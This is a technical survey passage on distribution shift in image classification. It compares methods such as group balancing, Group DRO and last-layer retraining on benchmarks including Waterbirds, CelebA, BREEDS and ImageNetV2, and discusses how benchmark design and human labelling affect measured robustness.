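Idrissi and colleagues tested simple balancing more thoroughly, trying 50 combinations of settings for each method and running each one five times. One version of balancing discards pictures until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 4 × 56 = 224 pictures for Waterbirds, less than 5% of the training set, but the background no longer predicts the bird.

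| | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
| Equal classes, by discarding pictures | 82.4 ± 1.7% | 79.9 ± 3.3% |
| Equal groups, by drawing them equally often | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
| Equal groups, by discarding pictures | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 85.6 ± 2.3% |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 86.9 ± 1.1% |

The last three rows are too close to rank with confidence. Discarding images was about seven times faster than Group DRO, and it was the only method that worked well without strong regularization. But Group DRO clearly led on one of the study's two text datasets, where the shortcut applied to only a small part of the data.

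Balancing only the classes does not remove the Waterbirds shortcut. If you discard landbirds until 1,113 remain, to match the number of waterbirds, about 95% of the remaining landbirds still have land backgrounds.

A network can reach 89% with 224 pictures, which suggests that Waterbirds is fairly easy for a network already trained on ImageNet, as all of these were. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether the standard benchmarks represent a real problem.

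### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that standard training on Waterbirds teaches a network most of what it needs to recognize the birds, but the network's last layer puts too much weight on the background. They trained a ResNet-50 on the dataset, then replaced the background of each test picture with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. It rose from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained only on pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

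Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the rest of the network and trains a new last layer on a small set with groups of equal size, which they took from the validation data. This is logistic regression on the network's features and takes minutes at most.

| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
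| New last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

These results match Group DRO. But the method can work only if the network has already learned the useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label and the object was a small photograph of a car or truck, the network did not learn the object well enough for a new last layer to recover it.

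They then applied the method to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a small test of whether these gains carry over to other shifts. Retraining the last layer on ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet (ImageNet images repainted in the styles of artworks) raised accuracy by 3.4 points on ImageNet-R and 0.9 on ImageNet-C. In a separate test with nine broad classes, a last layer trained on objects with shuffled backgrounds relied much less on the background but improved only slightly on renditions. This makes sense, because an odd background isn't the main difficulty in recognizing a cartoon.

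### Which methods need group labels

Someone has to label the groups, which can be expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) tries to avoid group labels for the training set by training a network briefly, collecting the pictures it gets wrong, and repeating those pictures many times when training a second network. The assumption is that the first network's mistakes are mostly pictures in which the shortcut fails.

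| Method | Group labels for training pictures | Group labels for validation pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, class balancing, Just Train Twice | no | to choose settings |
| Group DRO, group balancing | yes | to choose settings |
| New last layer | no | to train the layer and choose settings |

None of the methods needs a picture's group label at test time. But nearly all the published scores depend on group labels in the validation set, even for methods advertised as working without them. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

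### BREEDS and MetaShift

Waterbirds and CelebA each have only two classes and one named shortcut. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds larger tests from ImageNet without collecting or editing any pictures. It merges similar ImageNet classes into a broad class such as "dog", then trains models on some of the breeds and tests them on the others. For example, a model might train on poodles and terriers and then have to recognize a Dalmatian as a dog.

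WordNet's hierarchy of word meanings is poorly suited to grouping image classes. For instance, it puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", and its dog branch is 25 times as large as its cat branch. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by appearance and used it to make four tasks.

| Task | Broad classes | ImageNet classes in each | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 20 | mammal, appliance |
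| Entity-30 | 30 | 8 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | 17 | 4 | ape, bear |
| Non-living-26 | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

Within each broad class, Santurkar and colleagues randomly assign half of the ImageNet classes to training and the other half to testing. They call this subpopulation shift, although it is closer to domain generalization because the test groups are entirely new. The random split should make the two halves about equally difficult, which avoids the problem in WILDS of test domains that are harder than the training domains.

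Most of the models tested lost more than 30 points of accuracy on the new groups, though better models kept a larger share of theirs. People lost very little in a similar test, in which Mechanical Turk workers saw pictures from two broad classes and sorted new pictures between them. The class names were hidden so that the workers would judge by appearance alone. But the comparison is still a little unfair to the models, because anyone who saw a page of poodles and terriers would probably guess "dogs" and already know that Dalmatians are dogs.

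Retraining the last layer on the test groups recovered much of the lost accuracy but, unlike on Waterbirds, not all of it. Santurkar and colleagues also tried training against synthetic changes (adversarial examples, Gaussian noise, erased blocks and Stylized ImageNet), but none raised the share of accuracy that a model kept by more than a few percentage points.

BREEDS is still in use. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used its four tasks, among other datasets, to test a method that predicts a model's accuracy on unlabelled pictures. Across all the datasets, the method's predictions were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

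MetaShift, by Liang and Zou (2022), groups existing photographs by context instead of by subclass. In its cats-and-dogs task, the contexts are indoors and outdoors. The version most often used for worst-group accuracy has 2,276 training photographs, with 196 in the smallest group. Standard training gets 82.1% on the worst group, so the task has much less of a shortcut to remove than Waterbirds does. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of other benchmarks.

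### SubpopBench

By 2023 there were many methods for improving worst-group accuracy, mostly tested on a few datasets. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced SubpopBench, a benchmark comparing 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, and trained more than 10,000 models.

They describe each picture x by its core features (the bird) and an attribute a (the background), and split the probability of a label y into three factors:

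P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] · [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] · P(y)

The Waterbirds counts illustrate the last two factors. Suppose a bird is too blurry to identify, so the core features carry no information. P(y) is 0.232, the share of training pictures that show waterbirds. On water, the attribute factor is 3.67, because 95% of waterbirds have a water background compared with 25.9% of all birds. The probability of a waterbird is then 0.232 × 3.67, or 85%. On land, the same calculation gives 1.6%. A model that learned these probabilities could rely on them for pictures like its training data, but they would be wrong for a test set where the background carries no information about the type of bird.

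Yang and colleagues define four types of shift:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a label in training but not in testing, as in Waterbirds.
- Attribute imbalance: some attributes are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalization: some attributes in the test data never occur in training, as in BREEDS.

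One dataset can have several of these. Waterbirds has the first three.

Without attribute labels, the existing methods improved on standard training for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but they made little difference for attribute imbalance and none worked reliably for unseen attributes. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained only the last layer on balanced data. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance, but did not change it for attribute imbalance and lowered it by 0.4 points for unseen attributes. So the claim that standard training learns good enough features seems right for Waterbirds and CelebA but not in general.

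When group labels aren't available, they suggest picking the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs only the ordinary labels. On six datasets, models picked this way had a worst-group accuracy on average 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below for models picked by overall accuracy.

Worst-class accuracy can stand in for worst-group accuracy on CelebA because the worst group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class, and a model that recognizes more blond people usually recognizes more blond men. It wouldn't work for every shortcut. On validation data with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background would get 95% in both classes, so its worst-class accuracy would be misleadingly high. The actual Waterbirds validation set avoids this problem only because its makers knew the groups and balanced the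 backgrounds.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower precision on their worst class. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One model detects 25 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so its accuracy on sick patients, its worst group, is 50% and its precision is 71%. A more sensitive model detects 45 but raises 95 false alarms, so its worst-group accuracy is 90% but its precision is only 32%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

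### Generative classifiers and larger training sets

Li and colleagues also tested their diffusion classifier on Waterbirds and CelebA, again training every model from scratch. They used no group labels, even to choose settings.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 32.9% | 42.1% |
| Class balancing | 31.6% | 68.9% |
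| Diffusion classifier | 79.4% | 69.4% |

The gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is very large, but ordinary accuracy also rose, from 88.8% to 96.8%, and Li and colleagues found that the two followed the same trend as for other models. On CelebA the diffusion classifier was above the trend, which is a sign of effective robustness, although its worst-group accuracy was only half a point higher than that of class balancing.

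Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, sped up this kind of classifier by replacing the diffusion model with one that predicts an image piece by piece, in several random orders. Their classifier is up to 25 times faster, and its larger version scored 53.0% on ImageNet-R, compared with 40.2% for a diffusion classifier of similar size.

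More pre-training data also helps. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy consistently improved when they moved from networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1k to ones pre-trained on larger datasets.

### How much a worst-group score depends on the test

Standard training has had wildly different scores on Waterbirds:

| Study | How the network was trained | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
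| Sagawa and colleagues | one pass through the data | 6.7% |
| Li and colleagues | from scratch | 32.2% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | usual settings | 60.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | settings chosen by worst-class accuracy | 69.1% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | usual baseline | 74.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 combinations tried, chosen with group labels | 85.5% |

The differences between these baselines are larger than most of the gains reported for new methods. A gain over standard training is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better unless both methods had the same pre-training, group labels and amount of tuning.

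Worst-group accuracy is noisier when groups are small. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, Group DRO got 88.9% on the worst CelebA group with a standard error of 2.3 points, which corresponds to a group of only about 180 test pictures. Taking the lowest group score also biases the result downward. If a model's true accuracy were 90% in each of four groups of 180 pictures, the lowest measured score would average about 88%. With 64 such groups, it would average about 85%.

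Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting a group can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, since at least one part must have accuracy no higher than the whole group's. Looking for more groups therefore tends to turn up a worse score, and a high score shows only that the model does well on the groups someone chose to define. Imperfect group labels can still help in training, though. Sagawa and colleagues trained a CelebA model with a label for lipstick in place of gender, plus four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. It reached 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the gender label and 37.8% for standard training.

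A more serious problem is that real pictures often contain several shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were correlated with the label. They found that methods for reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on the other. For example, once balancing removes the correlation between background and label, the nearby object is the easiest clue left. A worst-group score based only on backgrounds can then improve while the model relies more on the object.

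## Which kinds of shift the benchmarks contain

The difference between training and test data in Waterbirds was chosen in advance. Most other benchmarks take their images from a new source, so several things can change at once. The table sorts the benchmarks by what changes: the images (covariate shift), the class frequencies (label shift), the labelling rule (concept shift) or the proportions of known groups (subpopulation shift).

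| Benchmark | Main kind | Reason | Doubtful point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | covariate | a program changes the pixels and the labels stay | at severity 5 the object can vanish, and the label with it |
| ImageNetV2 | covariate | new photographs, same classes in equal numbers | noisy votes loosened the labelling threshold, so more ambiguous pictures got in |
| ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | covariate | a drawn lighthouse is still a lighthouse | ImageNet's own rule rejected drawings |
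| ObjectNet | covariate | new rooms, rotations and viewpoints | the label is the object the worker was asked to photograph, even if a laptop is more prominent |
| ImageNet-A | covariate | unusual photographs of known classes | the filter used the labels: if two labels are plausible, the picture survives only with the one the networks missed |
| iWildCam | covariate and label | new backgrounds and different species frequencies | some ecologists give empty frames a species label |
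| Camelyon17 | covariate | different staining, with half the patches showing tumour in every split | the patients may differ too |
| FMoW | covariate, label and subpopulation | later years, with other shares of regions and building types | it is unclear how much each contributes |
| Waterbirds, CelebA | subpopulation | the same groups, weighted differently | CelebA's test set has about the training mix, so the shift comes only from scoring the worst group |
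| BREEDS | covariate | new breeds of a known class | its makers call it subpopulation shift |

Concept shift appears only in the last column. Label shift is easy to check by counting labels, but concept shift is hard to check because the same picture rarely appears in both datasets with different labels. Researchers therefore tend to assume it is absent. For example, Li and colleagues treat ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and FMoW all as covariate shift in their work on predicting accuracy without labels. They mean that the classes stay the same, which is a weaker condition than an unchanged labelling rule.

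### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, tried to measure the differences instead. They distinguish two cases. In diversity shift, the test pictures have features that the training pictures lack, or the other way round. In correlation shift, the features occur in both sets, but they go with different labels. Let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as the background, and let p and q be its training and test distributions. The two measures are:

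D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one of the sets

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features found in both

D_div and D_cor both range from 0 to 1. Suppose half the animals stand on grass and half on sand, in both training and testing. In training, 80% of the animals on grass are cows and 80% of those on sand are camels. In testing, both figures are 20%. On each background, the two label probabilities change by 0.6 each, so D_cor = ½ × (0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 0.6. D_div is 0 because the split between backgrounds stays the same. If every test animal stood on snow instead, D_div would be 1 and D_cor would be 0.

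Nobody has a list of such features for real photographs, so Ye and colleagues get a network to find them:

1. Train a network to tell whether a picture, given its label, comes from the training or the test data. Draw every class equally often, which removes any label shift.
2. Take the eight numbers that the network computes for each picture, and estimate how densely the pictures of each dataset fill the space of those numbers.
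3. Count regions where one density is practically zero towards diversity shift. Count regions where both are clearly above zero towards correlation shift.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST (digits whose colour predicts the label) | 0.00 | 0.55 |
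| CelebA, modified | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The method separates datasets built from distinct domains from those with a known shortcut, as one would hope, but the individual values look unreliable. Camelyon17's estimate is above the maximum of 1, and one of the PACS estimates reached 2.68 with a different network. ImageNet-R has oddly little diversity shift, given that PACS, which also contrasts drawings with photographs, has so much. ImageNetV2 has only ten pictures per class, and with so few, errors in the estimated densities can look like a changed correlation. The method seems good enough to sort datasets into two groups, but not to compare ImageNetV2 with CelebA.

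The two shifts require different remedies. A hospital with a new stain needs a model that works on colours absent from the training data. In the cow and camel example, the training data include plenty of grass, and the model has to classify the animal without relying on it. Penalising differences in average background between domains has no effect here, because half the pictures in each domain show grass. Group DRO can help if relying on the background gives wrong answers in some training group, but that does not prepare a model for an unfamiliar stain.

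Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods with standard training, adding a point for each dataset where a method did better and subtracting one where it did worse. No method scored above zero on both the four datasets with diversity shift and the three with correlation shift. RSC and MMD each scored +2 on the diversity datasets and −1 on the correlation datasets. Group DRO and a related method, VREx, each scored −1 on diversity and +1 on correlation. These results fit the theory, but the margins are tiny. CORAL earned a point on PACS with 81.6%, against 81.5% for standard training, and Group DRO and VREx earned their points only on the coloured digits.

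*OoD-Bench* also can't detect two of the four kinds of shift, because it removes label shift by balancing the classes and assumes that the labelling rule is fixed. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the scheme. It describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, and correlation shift as the result of a hidden variable that influences both the features and the label.

### 85,000 models on three constructed shifts

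Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, created shifts deliberately by choosing which pictures to train on. They describe each picture by its label and one other attribute, such as shape and colour, or tumour and hospital. If y is the label and a is the attribute, then

P(y) = Σₐ P(y|a) · P(a)

"A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" describes shifts in terms of an image's label y and an attribute a. A shift can change P(y|a), so that the attribute predicts the label only in training, or P(a), so that some attribute values become rare or disappear. In the paper's test data, every combination of label and attribute value is equally common. The paper reports results from more than 85,000 trained models, covering 19 methods and six datasets. Four of the datasets show simple shapes and objects, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

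| Shift | Example, when the task is to name a shape | Best methods overall |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | nearly all hearts are red in training | CycleGAN, a network that redraws a picture with a different attribute |
| Low-data drift | red shapes are rare in training | pre-training on ImageNet |
| Unseen data shift | no red shapes in training | pre-training, and ImageNet's usual cropping and similar alterations |

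The results behind these rankings varied a lot between datasets and tasks. Under unseen data shift, pre-training was best on the simple datasets, but not on Camelyon17 or iWildCam. Randomly changing the images' colours was essential on two of the simple datasets and harmful on Camelyon17. Every method was perfect when the models had to name the colour of an unseen shape, rather than the shape of an object in an unseen colour. Wiles and colleagues concluded that altering images helps if the changes resemble the way the images really vary, and that nobody can tell from a dataset alone which method will work best.

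They present their results as more encouraging than those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who found that nothing beat well-tuned standard training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because most of the gains came from pre-training and altered images, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already included in their standard training. Methods designed for domain generalization rarely did much better than training on altered images in either study.

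Jiang and Teney, in *OOD-Chameleon*, have since trained a model to choose a method based on a dataset's characteristics, such as the kind and size of the shift. It chose good methods for datasets and shifts that were not in its training data, so the choice is at least partly predictable from those characteristics.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Knowing that two things changed doesn't tell you which one caused the errors. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance between changed inputs and a changed labelling rule. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected error on input x under the old labelling rule, and R_Q(x) its expected error under the new one. These can only be compared on inputs that occur in both datasets, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S:

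s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The increase in error is then the sum of three parts:

- more hard inputs of a familiar kind: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]
- a changed labelling rule: E_S[R_Q − R_P]
- inputs that were rare or absent in training: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]

In an invented camera-trap example, the new cameras also take pictures at night, and the ecologists at those sites more often give empty frames a species label.

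| | Share, old cameras | Share, new cameras | Share in S | Error, old cameras | Error, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, animal visible | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Day, no animal visible | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Night | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 40% |

The overall error rises from 11% to 25.5%. On the shared distribution, it is 12.5% with the old labels and 17.5% with the new ones. So 1.5 of the 14.5 points come from a larger share of empty-looking frames, 5 from the labels and 8 from the night pictures. Reweighting the old photographs might recover some of the 1.5 points, and training on night photographs would help with the 8. Addressing the other 5 requires talking to the ecologists about the labels. The method can't show whether the labelling rule also differs at night, because there are no old night pictures to compare, so it attributes all 8 points to the inputs.

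With real data, the weights come from a classifier trained to tell the old inputs from the new ones. Each old example gets a weight proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), the probability that it belongs to the new data, which the classifier estimates. Because photographs vary so much, Cai and colleagues apply the method to a network's features instead of the pixels, as they did for FMoW. This makes the result harder to interpret, because if the features encode the grass but not the animal, the relationship between features and labels can change even though everybody labels pictures the same way.

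A model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. People of the same age and education can have different chances of employment in the two states, which is a real concept shift. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that this was the most common kind of shift in the tabular data they studied. Concept shifts are rarer in image benchmarks because a photograph usually contains what determines its label, whereas a row of census data leaves out the local job market.

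Models seem to lose accuracy on shifted test sets in large part because the images are harder. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scores each image by how easily a model confuses it with other classes. Shifted test sets had higher average scores than the original ones, and this accounted for much of the drop in accuracy.

### ImageNet-X and its sixteen factors

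None of these measurements shows what a hard picture looks like. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), people described all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images. An annotator saw each image beside three typical ones from its class and ticked which of 16 factors made it different. The factors include pose, background, size, lighting, colour, texture, occlusion (something blocking the object) and subcategory. The annotator also explained the choice in writing, and a language model used this text to pick the most important factor.

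The score for a factor is an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with that factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had an error rate 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall rate on images that differed in texture, occlusion or subcategory, so it got roughly a third of them wrong, compared with 16% overall. Pose and background differed from the typical images in about 80% of cases, yet models did comparatively well when either was the main difference. This is compatible with ObjectNet's results, because an ImageNet photograph of a chair from the side is a much milder change than a chair lying upside down on a bed.

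Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and found much the same weaknesses regardless of architecture or training method. Changing the colours of training images made models more robust to colour and brightness but less robust to pose.

The typical images in *ImageNet-X* are the ones that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so "different" partly means different from images that are easy for that model to classify. The factors on which models do worst also have the most labelling errors, so some of the apparent trouble with subcategories could come from annotation mistakes, such as dogs labelled with the wrong breed. *ImageNet-X* also describes variation within ImageNet, where the training and validation images had similar mixes of factors, so it can't show which factors changed in ImageNetV2 or in images from a new hospital.

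### When a test set rewards the shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many benchmarks can't test whether a model relies on spurious correlations, because the correlations still hold in the test data. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2025), an article about this work, gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of them show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If the X-rays from the test hospital also come mostly from treated patients, a model that looks for tubes will do well there but fail on the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

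In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen writes that for a test to be useful, the correlation between the spurious feature and the label has to reverse out of distribution or become weak enough. Suppose one model uses only an animal's shape and is right 80% of the time, whatever the background. Another also uses the background, and is right 90% of the time when the background is the usual one and 60% when it isn't. The shape-only model scores higher only if fewer than two-thirds of the test images have the usual background.

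| Share of pictures with the usual background | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 80% | 84% |
| 70% | 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 80% | 75% |

At 70% the distribution has shifted, but the model that uses the shortcut is still more accurate. The ranking changes only below 67%. Above that, models that do better in distribution by using the background also do better out of distribution, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues found this pattern in most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they checked. On such datasets, good results from standard training are not evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

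The *OoD-Bench* estimates partly agree, since they show no correlation shift in PACS, Terra Incognita or Camelyon17. The estimate for ImageNetV2 is harder to reconcile, because the relation between accuracy on the old and new test sets is almost perfectly linear, which one would not expect with a correlation shift of 0.49. This is another reason to distrust that number.

A test set that fails to expose shortcuts can still measure how well a model copes with a new stain or camera, so "misspecified" is too strong a word for the benchmarks if it means useless. The pattern also depends on which models one tests, as Teney and colleagues argued in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022).

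The most important qualification comes from a follow-up with the same lead author, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which test images each one classified correctly. They then searched for the subset of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worst, and checked it on models they had not used in the search.

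| Dataset | Full test set | Largest subset with a clearly negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |
| VLCS (everyday objects from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (about 40%) |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (about 75%) |

On Terra Incognita, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy at the new camera was 0.89 for all the photographs but −0.77 for a selected subset of up to 1,000. The bobcats in the subset were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out stood in the middle of the picture in daylight. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong had a weak one, so the selection method doesn't simply collect hard or mislabelled pictures.

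These subsets have the same weakness as ImageNet-A, because the researchers chose the pictures by how models performed on them. Testing on other models shows that the pattern isn't limited to a few networks, but it doesn't show that the pattern would hold for new photographs. Checking that requires a description of the subset good enough to collect more of it. "Bobcats in infrared" is a promising description. The chest X-rays are less clear, because one group of lung-lining conditions made up 68% of the selected images, only slightly more than its 61% share of the full set.

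## How well people do on the same images

A model may lose accuracy on a new test set partly because some images have wrong labels or are too dark or cluttered for anyone to recognize. Researchers can check this by testing people on both the original and new test sets. If people do equally well on both, the new images contain enough information to get the right answer, and the model's drop reflects a weakness in the model. If people's accuracy also falls, part of the model's drop comes from the images or their labels.

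### Trained labellers on ImageNetV2

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five people on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. All five co-wrote the paper, because it was hard to recruit others to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of images.

They first made a fairer set of labels. Over three months, three of the five reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 images from the two datasets, and marked each prediction correct or incorrect. As with the ReaL labels, an image could have several correct answers, and researchers call the resulting score multi-label accuracy.

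After a six-month break, all five labellers trained on 3,000 other images from the original validation set, and none from ImageNetV2. They practised on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, got help from a dog-show judge, and wrote a 400-page guide to telling the classes apart. Each person then labelled 1,000 images from each dataset in shuffled order, and could consult the guide and 100 training pictures per class. They took a median of 26 seconds per image.

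| | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNetV2, all classes | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
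| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Every model in the study lost between 5 and 8 points on ImageNetV2, while no person lost more than 1. Person A scored lower than AdvProp on the original images but lost 0.8 points, compared with AdvProp's 5.3, so people's smaller drops weren't just a result of scoring close to 100%.

People and models also misclassified different kinds of images. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, mostly of objects, including a cup and a nail. A person who can't tell two terriers apart will struggle to do so in both datasets, so it makes sense that people's scores barely changed. The 590 object classes take less expertise, so they are a better test of whether the new images are recognizable. People correctly classified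 at least 96.7% of the images in these classes, and the best model correctly classified 89.1%.

The new images may still be slightly harder for people. With 1,000 images per dataset, chance could hide a drop of one or two points in human accuracy. The labellers needed a little more time on the new images, with a median labelling time of a minute or less for 73% of them, compared with 77% of the original ones. This fits the finding by Engstrom and colleagues that fewer workers recognize the new pictures. But even on images that people labelled quickly, the best model's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 92.3%.

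Persons D and E had not seen the test images or their labels beforehand, and their scores were just as stable as those of persons A, B and C, who might have benefited from seeing both while making the answer key. The labellers had to judge human answers after the test, because the original key covered only labels that models had predicted. To limit bias, they mixed in model predictions and did not let anyone look up their own answers.

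The five experts only have to show that the correct answers can be found in the pictures, so it doesn't matter for this argument that they can't represent people in general. Shankar and colleagues did not test whether less trained people would be equally stable.

In Shankar and colleagues' results, multi-label scoring removes perhaps a third to a half of the models' usual drop on ImageNetV2, whereas Anzaku and colleagues attribute far more of the drop to extra labels. Some of the models in Anzaku and colleagues' study are newer and may really be more robust. But Shankar and colleagues had the same people judge both datasets, instead of combining two labelling efforts, so their estimate seems more trustworthy for the models they tested.

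### A small test on CIFAR-10

Recht and colleagues had already run a smaller comparison of this kind on CIFAR-10 and their new test set, CIFAR-10.1. From each set, they took roughly the 5% of images that the most models got wrong, 500 old images and 115 new ones. Nine graduate students sorted them into the ten classes without knowing which set each image came from. Their accuracy ranged from 67% to 85% on the old images and from 71% to 84% on the new ones. Four students did better on the old images and five on the new, and average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images.

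Recht and colleagues call this study preliminary, and it is weaker evidence than the ImageNet experiment. With only 115 new images, each student's score is uncertain by about eight points either way. The test also covered only the hardest 5% of images. A network whose error rate rises from about 7% on the old test set to 15% on the new one probably makes most of its additional mistakes on images the students didn't see.

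### Distorted images in the laboratory

ImageNetV2 is a mild shift, and people might not cope so well with stronger ones. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people on 17 sets of altered or unusual images, in 85,120 trials. Twelve sets used graded or on-off changes such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. The other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, pictures repainted in the style of artworks, and the cue-conflict pictures from the texture-bias experiments. The LAION-C team later ran its own human experiment.

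Participants sat in a dark room, 107 cm from a calibrated screen. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then clicked on one of 16 categories such as "chair" or "dog". The noise pattern interrupts the brain's later processing of the picture, which was meant to make the comparison fair because a standard network processes an image in a single pass.

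The experiment used only 16 categories because most people can't name a hundred dog breeds. To get a comparable answer from an ImageNet model, the researchers averaged its probabilities over all the ImageNet classes within each category. The categories cover 227 of the 1,000 classes, so the experiment can't test the fine distinctions that people found hardest on ImageNet.

Earlier networks had been much less robust than people to image distortions, but by 2021 the best of 52 tested models had caught up. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images beat the human average across the 17 test sets, and Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, beat it by a wide margin. CLIP came close to the human average. Adding training data improved robustness more than any change in architecture did, while training against adversarial examples made networks less robust to random distortions.

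The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets. People did better on sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and blurred images. The sketches, from ImageNet-Sketch, were the only set not made by editing photographs. The models' advantage on most kinds of digital damage therefore did not extend to the one natural shift tested, though a single set can't establish a general rule.

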